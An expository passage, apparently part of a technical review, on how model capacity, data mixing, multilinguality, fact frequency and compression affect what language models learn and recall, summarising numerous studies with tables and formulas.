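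The theorem doesn't give the size of the errors, and they may matter little in practice. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random final layer can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. The unavoidable errors can then fall on tokens the model would rarely choose.

### Small models that get worse late in training

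In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) proposed that the output bottleneck causes saturation, in which a small model gets worse late in training and then stops improving. They studied the Pythia models, which all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Loss rose late in training in models with up to 410 million parameters. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best to 73.4% at the end of training. On average, the smaller models' final loss was 8% higher than the trend for larger models predicted.

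The final layers of the small models changed abruptly at about the same time as the loss rose, and a few directions came to dominate. Godey and colleagues also attached new final layers of limited rank to several trained models. Performance got noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The small Pythia models have hidden dimensions below this level.

This is evidence that a narrow output layer reduces accuracy, but a limit on what the model can express cannot by itself explain why the model gets worse during training, because the limit stays the same and the model had better parameters earlier. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) also notes that researchers usually attributed saturation to limited capacity with little more than anecdotal support.

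In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by training 108 small models under varied conditions. One had 14 million parameters and matched the smallest Pythia model, except that it performed two operations in each layer one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia's loss rose late in training, but this model's did not. Another version, trained on less data with smaller batches, used far fewer directions in its final layer and still did not get worse. A narrow output layer is therefore not enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel design is the cause, but they did not establish this.

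*Lost in Backpropagation* examines how the final layer affects training, rather than what it can express. The error signal has to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network, and the paper reports that 95% to 99% of the signal's size is lost on the way. It also compares the training of models with 2 billion parameters that differ only in the rank of the final layer. The model with rank 4,096 needed about a sixteenth as much text as the one with rank 32 to reach the same loss.

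Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that lowering the rank of the final layer also changes the predictions the model can make. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the rank of only the gradient passed back through this layer raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the layer itself raised it by 0.18. The part of the gradient that is not passed back still trains the final layer.

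Murugan also offers a simpler explanation for the failure on the artificial language in which every sentence repeats one symbol. The model may have seen each symbol in too few separate sentences. With the largest vocabulary, each symbol appeared about 300 times in training, but in only about five sentences if each had 64 tokens. In a related task, a small model reached 100% accuracy after 128 separate examples of each symbol, but only 26.6% after two examples that each repeated it 64 times. These experiments weaken the original study's causal claim, but they used far smaller models, so they don't rule out an effect at larger sizes.

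### Written steps as extra computation

When a model writes intermediate steps, each new token goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again, so the number of operations it can perform in sequence grows with the length of its output. In the five-item example, the model can write down the new order after each swap, so it can work out each order from just the previous one and the next swap.

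Merrill and Sabharwal's limit does not apply to a model that reads its own output in this way. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) cites a later theorem that a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states, including the order of five items, if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

In Lee's experiments, written steps greatly improved how well Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, tracked five items through a list of reorderings. Without written steps, it got 3 of 100 lists right when each had only two reorderings, usually giving the second reordering as the answer. With written steps, it got 96 of 100 right. It made no errors on lists of 8, 16 or 32 reorderings, but got the whole sequence of states right in only six of eight lists of 128 and one of four lists of 256.

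The depth limit cannot explain why the model failed without written steps, since joining two reorderings takes only one round. The model could join them in writing but had not learned to do so in its layers. Written steps can therefore help a model with calculations that its layers could in principle perform, as well as with those they could not.

Lee also gave ten models five lists, each with 1,000 room swaps among five people, and let them reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five lists. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four solved none. Sonnet typically wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning per swap and GPT-6.1 Sol about 16. In a second test, seven of the ten models, including the four that had solved none, only had to copy out the swaps while an ordinary program applied them in order. All seven got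 every list right, so the weaker models had failed at combining the swaps rather than reading them.

A model also has more chances to make a mistake in a longer chain of steps. Dziri and colleagues prove that if a model makes independent mistakes at a constant rate and rarely recovers from them, its chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. At one mistake per 1,000 steps, it would complete 1,000 steps without error only 37% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it could make only about one mistake per 10,000 steps. A model that checks and corrects its work can do better than this.

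Whether written steps replace shortcuts depends on how the model learns to use the steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to write each state in turn and built in a bias towards recent tokens. These models tracked the switch perfectly on longer sequences and with different proportions of flips. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on written steps, but it failed on multiplication problems larger than those in training. The results may differ because each update of the switch needs only the last state and the next input, while long multiplication requires the model to find the right digits among many earlier results.

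The written steps may also have little to do with the answer. When Dziri and colleagues' models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size they had not seen in training, 82.3% of their correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. The models may have remembered some of these products from their original training. A method that checks only the final answer, as reinforcement learning often does, would reward these answers despite the errors in the working.

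## Experiments in which several sources compete for one network

The storage experiments mostly gave each network a single kind of data, but developers train language models on mixtures that combine a large amount of web text with smaller collections, such as encyclopaedias, mathematics or text in less common languages. A network trained on a mixture can fail to learn a small source even when it has ample capacity to store it. It can learn almost nothing from a collection of unrelated facts, whereas learning one language partly helps with others, and accuracy on languages falls more gradually.

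### Biographies mixed into web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. The biographies followed Allen-Zhu and Li's design, with five random details about each person and varied wording. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it continued with exactly the right answer.

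The mixing ratio is the share of the training text that comes from one source, here the biographies. The table shows how it affected a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Mixing ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
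| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The change was sharper in a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was near zero at ratios up to 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4. Increasing the model's size at a fixed ratio also made accuracy jump from near zero to more than 60%, and the jump came at a smaller size when the ratio was higher. The loss on biographies changed abruptly too, so the jump doesn't come only from requiring exact answers.

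The models had enough capacity to store the biographies. Excluding names, the five details come to about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits for 320,000 people. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold about 140 million bits.

Below the threshold, the models apparently learned which cities and employers could appear in the biographies, but not which belonged to whom. Random guesses among the possible answers would be right 0.44% of the time. The 410-million-parameter model scored 0.39% to 0.45% at ratios of 0.1 to 0.3, and zero if it had seen no biographies.

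At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. At ratios above 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training needed, as would be expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 0.4, the training needed grew much faster as the ratio fell. At 0.25, the model took more than 2.9 times as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

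### Filling a knapsack by value per bit

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a fully trained model as an ideal learner that uses its capacity wherever doing so most reduces the average training loss. This is like filling a knapsack that has a weight limit with the goods worth most per kilogram.

All the biographies appear equally often, so each bit of capacity used to store them reduces the loss by the same amount until the learner has stored them all. With web text, each further bit reduces the loss by less, because the first bits can store common patterns that help with many sentences, and later ones rarer details that help with few. The mixing ratio determines how much each reduction counts towards the average loss.

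Suppose a learner has four equal blocks of capacity, and the biographies would fill two. The numbers below are invented. A block's value is how much it reduces the loss on its own source, multiplied by that source's share of the training text.

| Use of one block | Loss saved per token of that source | Value at ratio 0.2 | Value at ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block of web patterns | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.420 |
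| Second block of web patterns | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Third block of web patterns | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Fourth block of web patterns | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Fifth block of web patterns | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| Either block of biographies | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.150 |

At a ratio of 0.2, the four most valuable blocks are all web patterns, so the learner stores no biographies. At 0.3, both blocks of biographies are worth more than the third block of web patterns, so the learner stores every biography. Extra capacity would also let it store every biography. With six blocks and a ratio of 0.2, it would fill four with web patterns and two with biographies.

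The same reasoning gives a formula for the threshold. Let r be the mixing ratio and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Suppose the loss on web text falls towards its minimum as A/M^α, where M is the learner's capacity and A and α are constants. One more bit for web text is then worth (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1), and one more bit for biographies is worth r × p. The two are equal when

r/(1 − r) = αA / (p × M^(α+1))

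When r is small, the critical ratio is therefore proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)), so it falls as the model grows and rises if the same share of text covers more facts.

Gu and colleagues tested the effect of model size using 10,000 biographies that together made up 1% of the training text, some appearing much more often than others. For each model, they estimated how frequent a biography had to be for the model to recall at least 80% of its details. This threshold fell in proportion to 1/M^1.152, where M is model size. The measured loss on web text gave an α of about 0.283, so the predicted exponent was about 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

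The main experiments fit the formula less well. The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters as the smaller one and four times as many biographies to learn. Extrapolating from the smaller model's threshold with either the measured or the predicted exponent gives a critical ratio below 0.2 for the larger model. But the larger model learned almost nothing at 0.3, and at 0.2 its accuracy was still near zero after training four times as long, with about 200 exposures to each biography. This suggests that the threshold depended on more than ideal use of capacity.

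### Capacity or speed of learning

Other results also suggest that part of the problem is how training finds a solution. Gu and colleagues saw a threshold in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained it on only one billion tokens, with 10,000 biographies. At about 3 unpredictable bits per token, that text contains about 3 billion bits. The model could hold almost 14 billion at 2 bits per parameter, so a shortage of storage probably doesn't explain its failure at low ratios.

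They also found thresholds for learning to calculate the slope between two points. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document that contained the word "slope" with worked examples of this calculation, then mixed the collection with web text. At a mixing ratio of 0.4, a 70-million-parameter model saw fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems but solved 60% of randomly chosen test problems, so it must have learned a procedure. At low ratios, the model did not learn the procedure.

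A second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99, also had a threshold. At a ratio of 0.5, a model of the same size reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, compared with about 26% for always answering 99.

Limited storage explains the thresholds for biographies more easily than those for procedures. A procedure for finding slopes should take up little room and helps with every slope problem, so its value per bit should be high even when such problems are rare. Gu and colleagues suggest that reasoning also depends on memorised knowledge. Training may also have trouble finding the procedure when examples are far apart.

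In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) gives an explanation of this second kind. He argues that a mechanism with several necessary parts brings no benefit until the last parts are in place together, and that unfinished mechanisms decay unless useful examples come often enough. In his experiments on small language models, a new ability appeared in all ten runs where the concentration of relevant examples was above a certain level, and in none of the twelve runs where it was below. He did not test biographies, and part of his theory relies on an assumption that nobody has proved for transformers.

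Both explanations imply that a fact's frequency in the mixture matters more than how many times a model sees it in total. They also agree with Gu and colleagues' finding that training on fewer biographies, or adding shorter versions of them, can help a model learn more. They differ on whether a model below the threshold has no capacity left or has failed to start learning.

### Sources that lose only their rare parts

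Real collections are less uniform than the biographies. A programming site contains both common and obscure commands, so its parts differ in value per bit. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) apply competition for capacity to such sources. They assume that all sources share basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has specialised skills, a few common and many rare. A model with limited capacity learns each source's skills in order of frequency, up to a cut-off that depends on the mixture.

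A small source then loses its rare skills first and keeps the common ones. In their model, once the network has learned a source's x most common skills, the loss from the remaining skills is proportional to 1/x^b. If two sources have the same difficulty and b is 0.5, a source that supplies 10% of the text receives about 19% of the capacity for specialised skills. The biographies disappear all at once because, apart from the lists of possible answers, they have no common part worth learning before the rest.

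Dai and Zheng tested this on 64 models with one billion parameters each, every one trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. Their formula for competition predicted the loss on each source with an average error of 2.06%. The best existing formula, which describes the data without explaining it, had an error of 2.21% and used many more adjustable constants. This small difference is only modest evidence that competition for capacity is the cause. Adding a term for the number of examples from each source reduced the error to 1.53%, so that number seems to matter as well.

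### The curse of multilinguality

Languages make a good test of sharing because they use different words to describe much the same world. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models on text in 7 to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which had little text. Adding more languages then reduced accuracy in all of them, a decline the researchers called the curse of multilinguality. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

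Widening the models partly removed the loss in accuracy from adding languages. With extra width, a 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but a still wider 100-language model did not. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the vocabulary, because all the languages shared a fixed 150,000 tokens. In another experiment, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the number of parameters constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, so the way parameters are divided matters as well as their total.

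The vocabulary is not the whole cause, since *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports the same decline in models that read text as images and have no token vocabulary. The researchers kept the data and computation for each language constant, but adding languages still reduced performance on all five benchmarks. A larger model trained on all the languages did better on every benchmark than the smaller model trained on only four.

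Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, separated languages with little text from those with plenty. They trained more than 10,000 models, with at most 45 million parameters, covering 252 languages. Each model had a target language, and the researchers added text from ten other languages without removing any target-language text or changing the target language's vocabulary. They expressed the effect on performance as an equivalent change in the amount of target-language text.

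| Text in the target language | Effect of adding other languages | Equivalent change in target-language text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Better | Up to 33% more |
| 1 billion tokens, largest models | Worse | 63% less |
| 1 billion tokens, smallest models | Worse | 88% less |

The storage estimates help explain this split. At 3 bits per token, a million tokens contain about 3 million bits, which even the smallest of these models could hold. Models trained on that little text lacked evidence about the target language, and other languages supplied some. A billion tokens contain about 3 billion bits, far more than 45 million parameters can store, so each added language competed for capacity that was already too small.

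### How much larger a model has to be

The penalty is milder in larger models. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and data in more than 400 languages. They fitted the loss in each language to the formula

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in that language. The other symbols are constants. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and it grows as languages are added. The third is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks slightly because languages help one another. With N and D fixed, four times as many languages raise the second term by about 16% and lower the third by about 5%.

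To serve four times as many languages without increasing the loss in any of them, a developer would need about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would then have 32% less text than before. If every language needed separate storage, the model would have to be about four times as large. The much smaller increase in parameters suggests that languages share most of what a model learns.

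In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found almost no penalty to English from adding other languages to the training data of models with 3 billion parameters. They kept English at 40% of the 100 billion training tokens and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When these languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave rare languages more weight, the loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

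This result is partly because Foroutan and colleagues added languages in order of frequency, so in natural proportions the last few hundred made up only a small part of the mixture. They conclude that the number of languages matters less than the model's capacity and the amount and quality of text in each language. They say much of the penalty from giving rare languages more weight comes from the noisier text available in those languages.

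The effects of exposure and capacity are hard to separate. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that performance at correcting informal spelling fell by about 40% with twelve languages when the total amount of training text grew with each added language, and by about 52% when the total was fixed. The larger fall suggests that having less training text per language made matters worse, but the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining decline came from limited capacity and how much from interference between languages.

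In theory, a model can represent many languages together without a large penalty. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) show this in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* for the lists of numbers that represent meanings in a model. "Dog" and the German "Hund" can share one list for the concept, followed by a few extra numbers, or dimensions, that identify the language. The number of extra dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and about 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. The proof covers how a layer can arrange meanings, but not how much storage a model needs for each language's words and grammar.

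### When related languages help

The similarity of the added languages to the target language matters most when the target has little text. In Chang and colleagues' largest models, adding similar languages to a million tokens of the target language helped as much as having 33% more target-language text, on average, compared with 22% for dissimilar ones. Similar sentence structure explained most of the benefit that the researchers could account for, and shared vocabulary explained little more. When the target language had plenty of text, adding similar languages did slightly more harm than adding dissimilar ones, which surprised the researchers.

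Longpre and colleagues used models with 2 billion parameters to estimate how 38 languages affect one another in pairs. A score of zero means that a model trained on equal amounts of both languages needs twice as much text in total to match a model trained on the target language alone. A positive score means that the second language helps. On average, languages interfered with each other, but less when they shared a script (−0.23) than when they did not (−0.39). Some close relatives, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped one another.

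Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the languages can use the same tokens. The pixel models, which have no tokens, provide some support for this, since adding languages in a familiar script reduced their performance as much as adding languages in new scripts.

A large unrelated language can also help. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English helped about as much as Russian until the added language took up more than half of the text. Beyond that point, when the other languages had little text, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

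Languages with little text therefore benefit mainly by borrowing from other languages, while accuracy falls generally for languages with plenty of text. None of these studies reports that a model failed to learn a language at all, as happened with the biographies. Even a rare language shares grammar and subject matter with the rest of the mixture, so a model can reduce its loss on that language without storing much that is specific to it. An invented person's birthday shares nothing comparable with the other data, so the model mostly leaves such facts out.

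### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers often compare mixtures by training small models, because training a large model on each mixture would cost too much. Thresholds make this risky, because a small model may learn nothing from a source that a larger one would learn well, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the source is useless. A mixing ratio that suits a large model may also be too low for a small one.

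The method can still work for overall comparisons of mixtures. *Olmix* (2026) reports that rankings based on models with 15 million parameters or more had a rank correlation of about 0.89 with rankings based on models with one billion, where 1 means perfect agreement. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. Dai and Zheng used results from models with 122 million and 200 million parameters to choose effective mixtures for models with one billion and 700 million. These comparisons average over many skills, so a few skills that appear suddenly have little effect on the ranking.

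Predictions about a particular skill or small source are less reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' benchmark scores are often noisy or no better than chance, and that their loss on general text predicts later performance poorly. Loss on the small source itself may not be a reliable predictor either, since Gu and colleagues saw it change abruptly too.

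Experiments with small models can also overstate the harm from mixing. Chang and colleagues warned that a model big enough for many high-resource languages might be impractically large, but their models had at most 45 million parameters. Longpre and colleagues trained larger models, which needed far less extra capacity than that warning suggested.

Testing models of several sizes gives a better forecast of what a larger model will learn than testing one. If Gu and colleagues' power law holds for a source, a developer can measure how frequent a fact must be for models of two or three sizes to learn it, then extrapolate to a larger model. If the developer tests only one small model and it scores near zero, the size needed to learn the source could be slightly larger or much larger.

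## Observations of released and compressed models

In the mixture experiments, researchers chose how often each fact appeared. For a released model, they have to count appearances in the training text, which is possible only if the developer has published it. These counts show that language models recall common facts much better than rare ones, but not whether a model missed a rare fact because it lacked capacity or because the fact appeared too few times in training.

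### Recall and the number of relevant documents

Most facts in a large text collection appear only a few times, and researchers call them long-tail knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how well models learn these facts. For each question in two general-knowledge datasets, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For the question "Where was Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

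BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of questions with about 10,000. These counts overstate how often the model saw each fact. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may state the fact only about three times.

People who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, as did models given the relevant paragraph in the prompt. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few,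 most of which the first model had already got wrong.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and found that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions. A lack of storage cannot explain a figure this large, because at 2 bits per parameter such a model could hold about half a million times as many bits as the 490 gigabytes of English text in BLOOM's training data. If the trend did continue that far, size would have to help in some other way, perhaps by letting a model learn more from each exposure to a fact.

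### Predicting recall from frequency, specificity and size

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, try to predict which facts a model will recall from its training text and its size. Their score, Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI), uses the share of documents that contain the subject, P(s), the answer, P(o), and both, P(s,o):

I = P(s,o) × log₂[P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

MI = log₂ I, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

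SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ)

where Φ is the number of parameters. The fraction in the first line compares how often the subject and answer appear together with how often they would do so by chance, which measures how specific the link is. Suppose a subject and its answer share 100 documents out of a million, and the answer appears in 10,000. If the subject appears in 200 documents, chance would produce two shared ones, and I is about 0.00056. If it appears in 5,000, chance would produce 50, and I is only 0.0001.

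Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters on 12,671 facts of 15 types, such as birthplaces and occupations. They worded each fact 20 ways and ran each wording 20 times. They then grouped facts with similar scores and fitted a straight line relating accuracy to score for each model. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

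| Model | Logarithm of shared documents | MI | SMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.524 | 0.701 | 0.705 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.602 | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 0.593 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 0.644 | 0.764 | 0.766 |

Specificity matters most for rare facts. Among the fifth of facts with the fewest shared documents, the document count gave an R² of 0.047 for the largest Pythia model, while SMI gave 0.757. For example, the football club Csepel SC appears in 398 documents, but 172 of them also mention Budapest, and a model placed the club's headquarters there 65.5% of the time. Paris and Europe share 3.8 million documents, yet accuracy on the prompt "Paris is located in" was 4.3%. This is partly a fault of the test, because "France" is also correct.

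The size term has almost no effect on SMI. Going from 14 million to 12 billion parameters raises the SMI of a fact with an MI of 0.5 from 0.486 to 0.490. The high R² values also don't show that SMI can predict how much more a larger model would recall, because each model has its own fitted line. Predictions for single facts are much less accurate than those for groups. For the largest Pythia model, the typical error was about 27 percentage points with SMI and 30 with the document count. In the five smallest models, the document count gave slightly smaller errors than SMI.

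Even for facts with the highest possible SMI, the fitted lines for four of the larger models predicted an accuracy of only 53% to 63%. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence of an upper bound on how much a model can retain from training on text. But accuracy also depended on wording. One model's score on birthplaces ranged from 18.6% to 28.2% across the 20 wordings, so the average can stay low even when the model has stored the facts.

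### Facts that models store but fail to recall

In Calderon and colleagues' passage-completion test, the share of facts that Gemma 3 models had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. In the strongest models, a fact's rarity had much more effect on recall than on encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited pages.

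Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the source text and 74% when it reversed that direction. Reversed questions were no harder when the answers were multiple-choice, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

Models that reasoned before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also compares models with reasoning on and off, which leaves their stored knowledge unchanged. Reasoning improved answers to multi-step questions no more than answers to simple ones, so it seems to help models retrieve facts as well as derive them. The models in the earlier studies may therefore have stored some of the rare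 facts they got wrong.

### What models answer when they get rare facts wrong

If models distort rare facts towards common ones, their wrong answers should be unusually popular. *Popular but Wrong* measures an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. The table gives the range across the open models tested.

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers more popular than the correct one |
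|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 21% to 72% | 48% to 64% |
| Who performed this song? | 12% to 36% | 44% to 60% |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 4% to 13% | 69% to 79% |

Only the birthplace errors drift strongly towards answers with pages in more languages. On films, ChatGPT's errors went the other way. Its typical wrong director had pages in 5 languages and the correct one in 21. On birthplaces, its typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages and the correct one in 75, and ChatGPT named the same few cities repeatedly. A large city is a sensible guess when a model has stored nothing about a player, so this pattern could reflect missing information rather than distorted memory. The models were still confident. One got only 4.2% of the birthplaces right but gave its answers an average probability of 79%.

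*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also points towards omission. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were errors unrelated to what the model had learned about the subject, and 1% were mistaken associations, which drew on that knowledge. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%.

Models often choose a wrong answer when it is popular. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tests 22 models on multiple-choice questions, keeping the question and correct answer fixed while varying the popularity of the wrong options. In the conditions designed to mislead the models, the correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option was −0.89. This correlation is partly a result of the design, because when the wrong options are the popular ones, every error is a popular choice. The test also doesn't show what a model would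 have answered without being given options.

There is little evidence about what kinds of errors models make. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sorts 200 errors into uncertain answers, irrelevant information and wrong names, and finds no significant link between the type of error and the fact's popularity. Refusals have been studied even less. Calderon and colleagues graded more than 95% of responses as right or wrong. The rest included refusals, but the prompts told models to give only an answer. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also describes failures on rare knowledge as poorly characterised.

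### What image networks lose under compression

Developers compress networks so that they need less memory and computation to run. Pruning sets some parameters to zero, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Both reduce how much information the parameters can hold, so researchers can use them as another way to see what a network loses when capacity is short.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average, and the test images whose most common label across the 30 networks changed.

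| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit parameters | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit parameters, fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Accuracy fell sharply for a few classes and rose slightly for others. The smallest counts of affected classes mean little, because Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, which about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance. Rounding to 16 bits barely changed accuracy but altered the predicted label of 2,019 images, so the model was probably nearly undecided on many of them. The effects of heavy pruning are well above that level.

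Hooker and colleagues say that compression damages performance on the long tail of unusual images, but many of the affected images were also ambiguous. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Uncompressed networks classified only 40% of the affected images correctly. Compression therefore removed distinctions that the full networks already made poorly, some of which reflected errors in the data.

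### Recall and reasoning in compressed language models

*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) tests factual recall and the use of information in the prompt in six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Removing more than 30% of the parameters harmed recall, but the models could still learn a task from examples in the prompt after losing 60% to 70%. Similarly, small unpruned models differed from larger ones more in recall than in learning from the prompt. This fits the idea that arbitrary facts need more storage than general procedures.

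Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Stratified Knowledge in Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, measured the effect of quantisation in 384 compressed versions of OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy to the formula

accuracy ≈ C × N^α × (log₂ S)^β × G^γ × (log₂ B)^δ

where N is the number of parameters, B the bits stored per parameter, S the number of text samples used to tune the rounding, and G the number of parameters that share a rounding scale. C is a constant.

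| Exponent | Recall of facts | Common-sense and science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, α | 0.237 | 0.086 |
| Tuning samples, β | 0.158 | 0.060 |
| Bits per parameter, δ | 0.790 | 0.256 |

By this formula, going from 8 bits to 4 reduces accuracy by about 27% on recall and 10% on the other questions. Going from 8 to 2 reduces it by 58% and 25%.

The two kinds of test are not directly comparable, though. The common-sense and science questions are multiple-choice, so a model can score 25% by guessing among four options, or 50% between two, while its recall score can fall almost to zero. If a model drops from 60% to 45% on four-option questions, its score falls by a quarter, but it loses 43% of its advantage over guessing. These questions also need little step-by-step calculation. In a 2026 revision that used newer models, Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning was the ability most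 sensitive to the number of bits, and that it collapsed at 2 bits.

A lower reasoning score may also reflect a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) attributes many errors to overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning when it should stop. Overthinking accounted for 26% of errors at full precision and 52% at 3 bits, and these errors rose 7.3-fold. The figures imply that other errors also rose, by a factor of about 2.4, so overthinking explains only part of the increase.

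Compression therefore harms recall more than reasoning on some tests, but not in general. Rounding may erase a fact by disturbing the parameters that store it, and it can make a long calculation fail because small disturbances add up or lead to a wrong step.

### Separating lack of capacity from too few exposures

Both explanations predict that accuracy rises with a fact's frequency, because a model has few chances to learn a rare fact and gains little from using capacity to store it. Both also predict that larger models will do better, because they have more capacity and can learn from fewer exposures.

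A rough count suggests that too little exposure to each fact was a large part of BLOOM's problem. Even at 1 bit per parameter, its 176 billion parameters could hold more than twelve times the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is enough for English Wikipedia and textbooks. A fact with ten relevant documents was perhaps stated clearly three times in the training data, whereas the storage experiments used 100 to 1,000 exposures per fact. But BLOOM also had to learn dozens of other languages and programming code, and nobody knows how much of its capacity they used.

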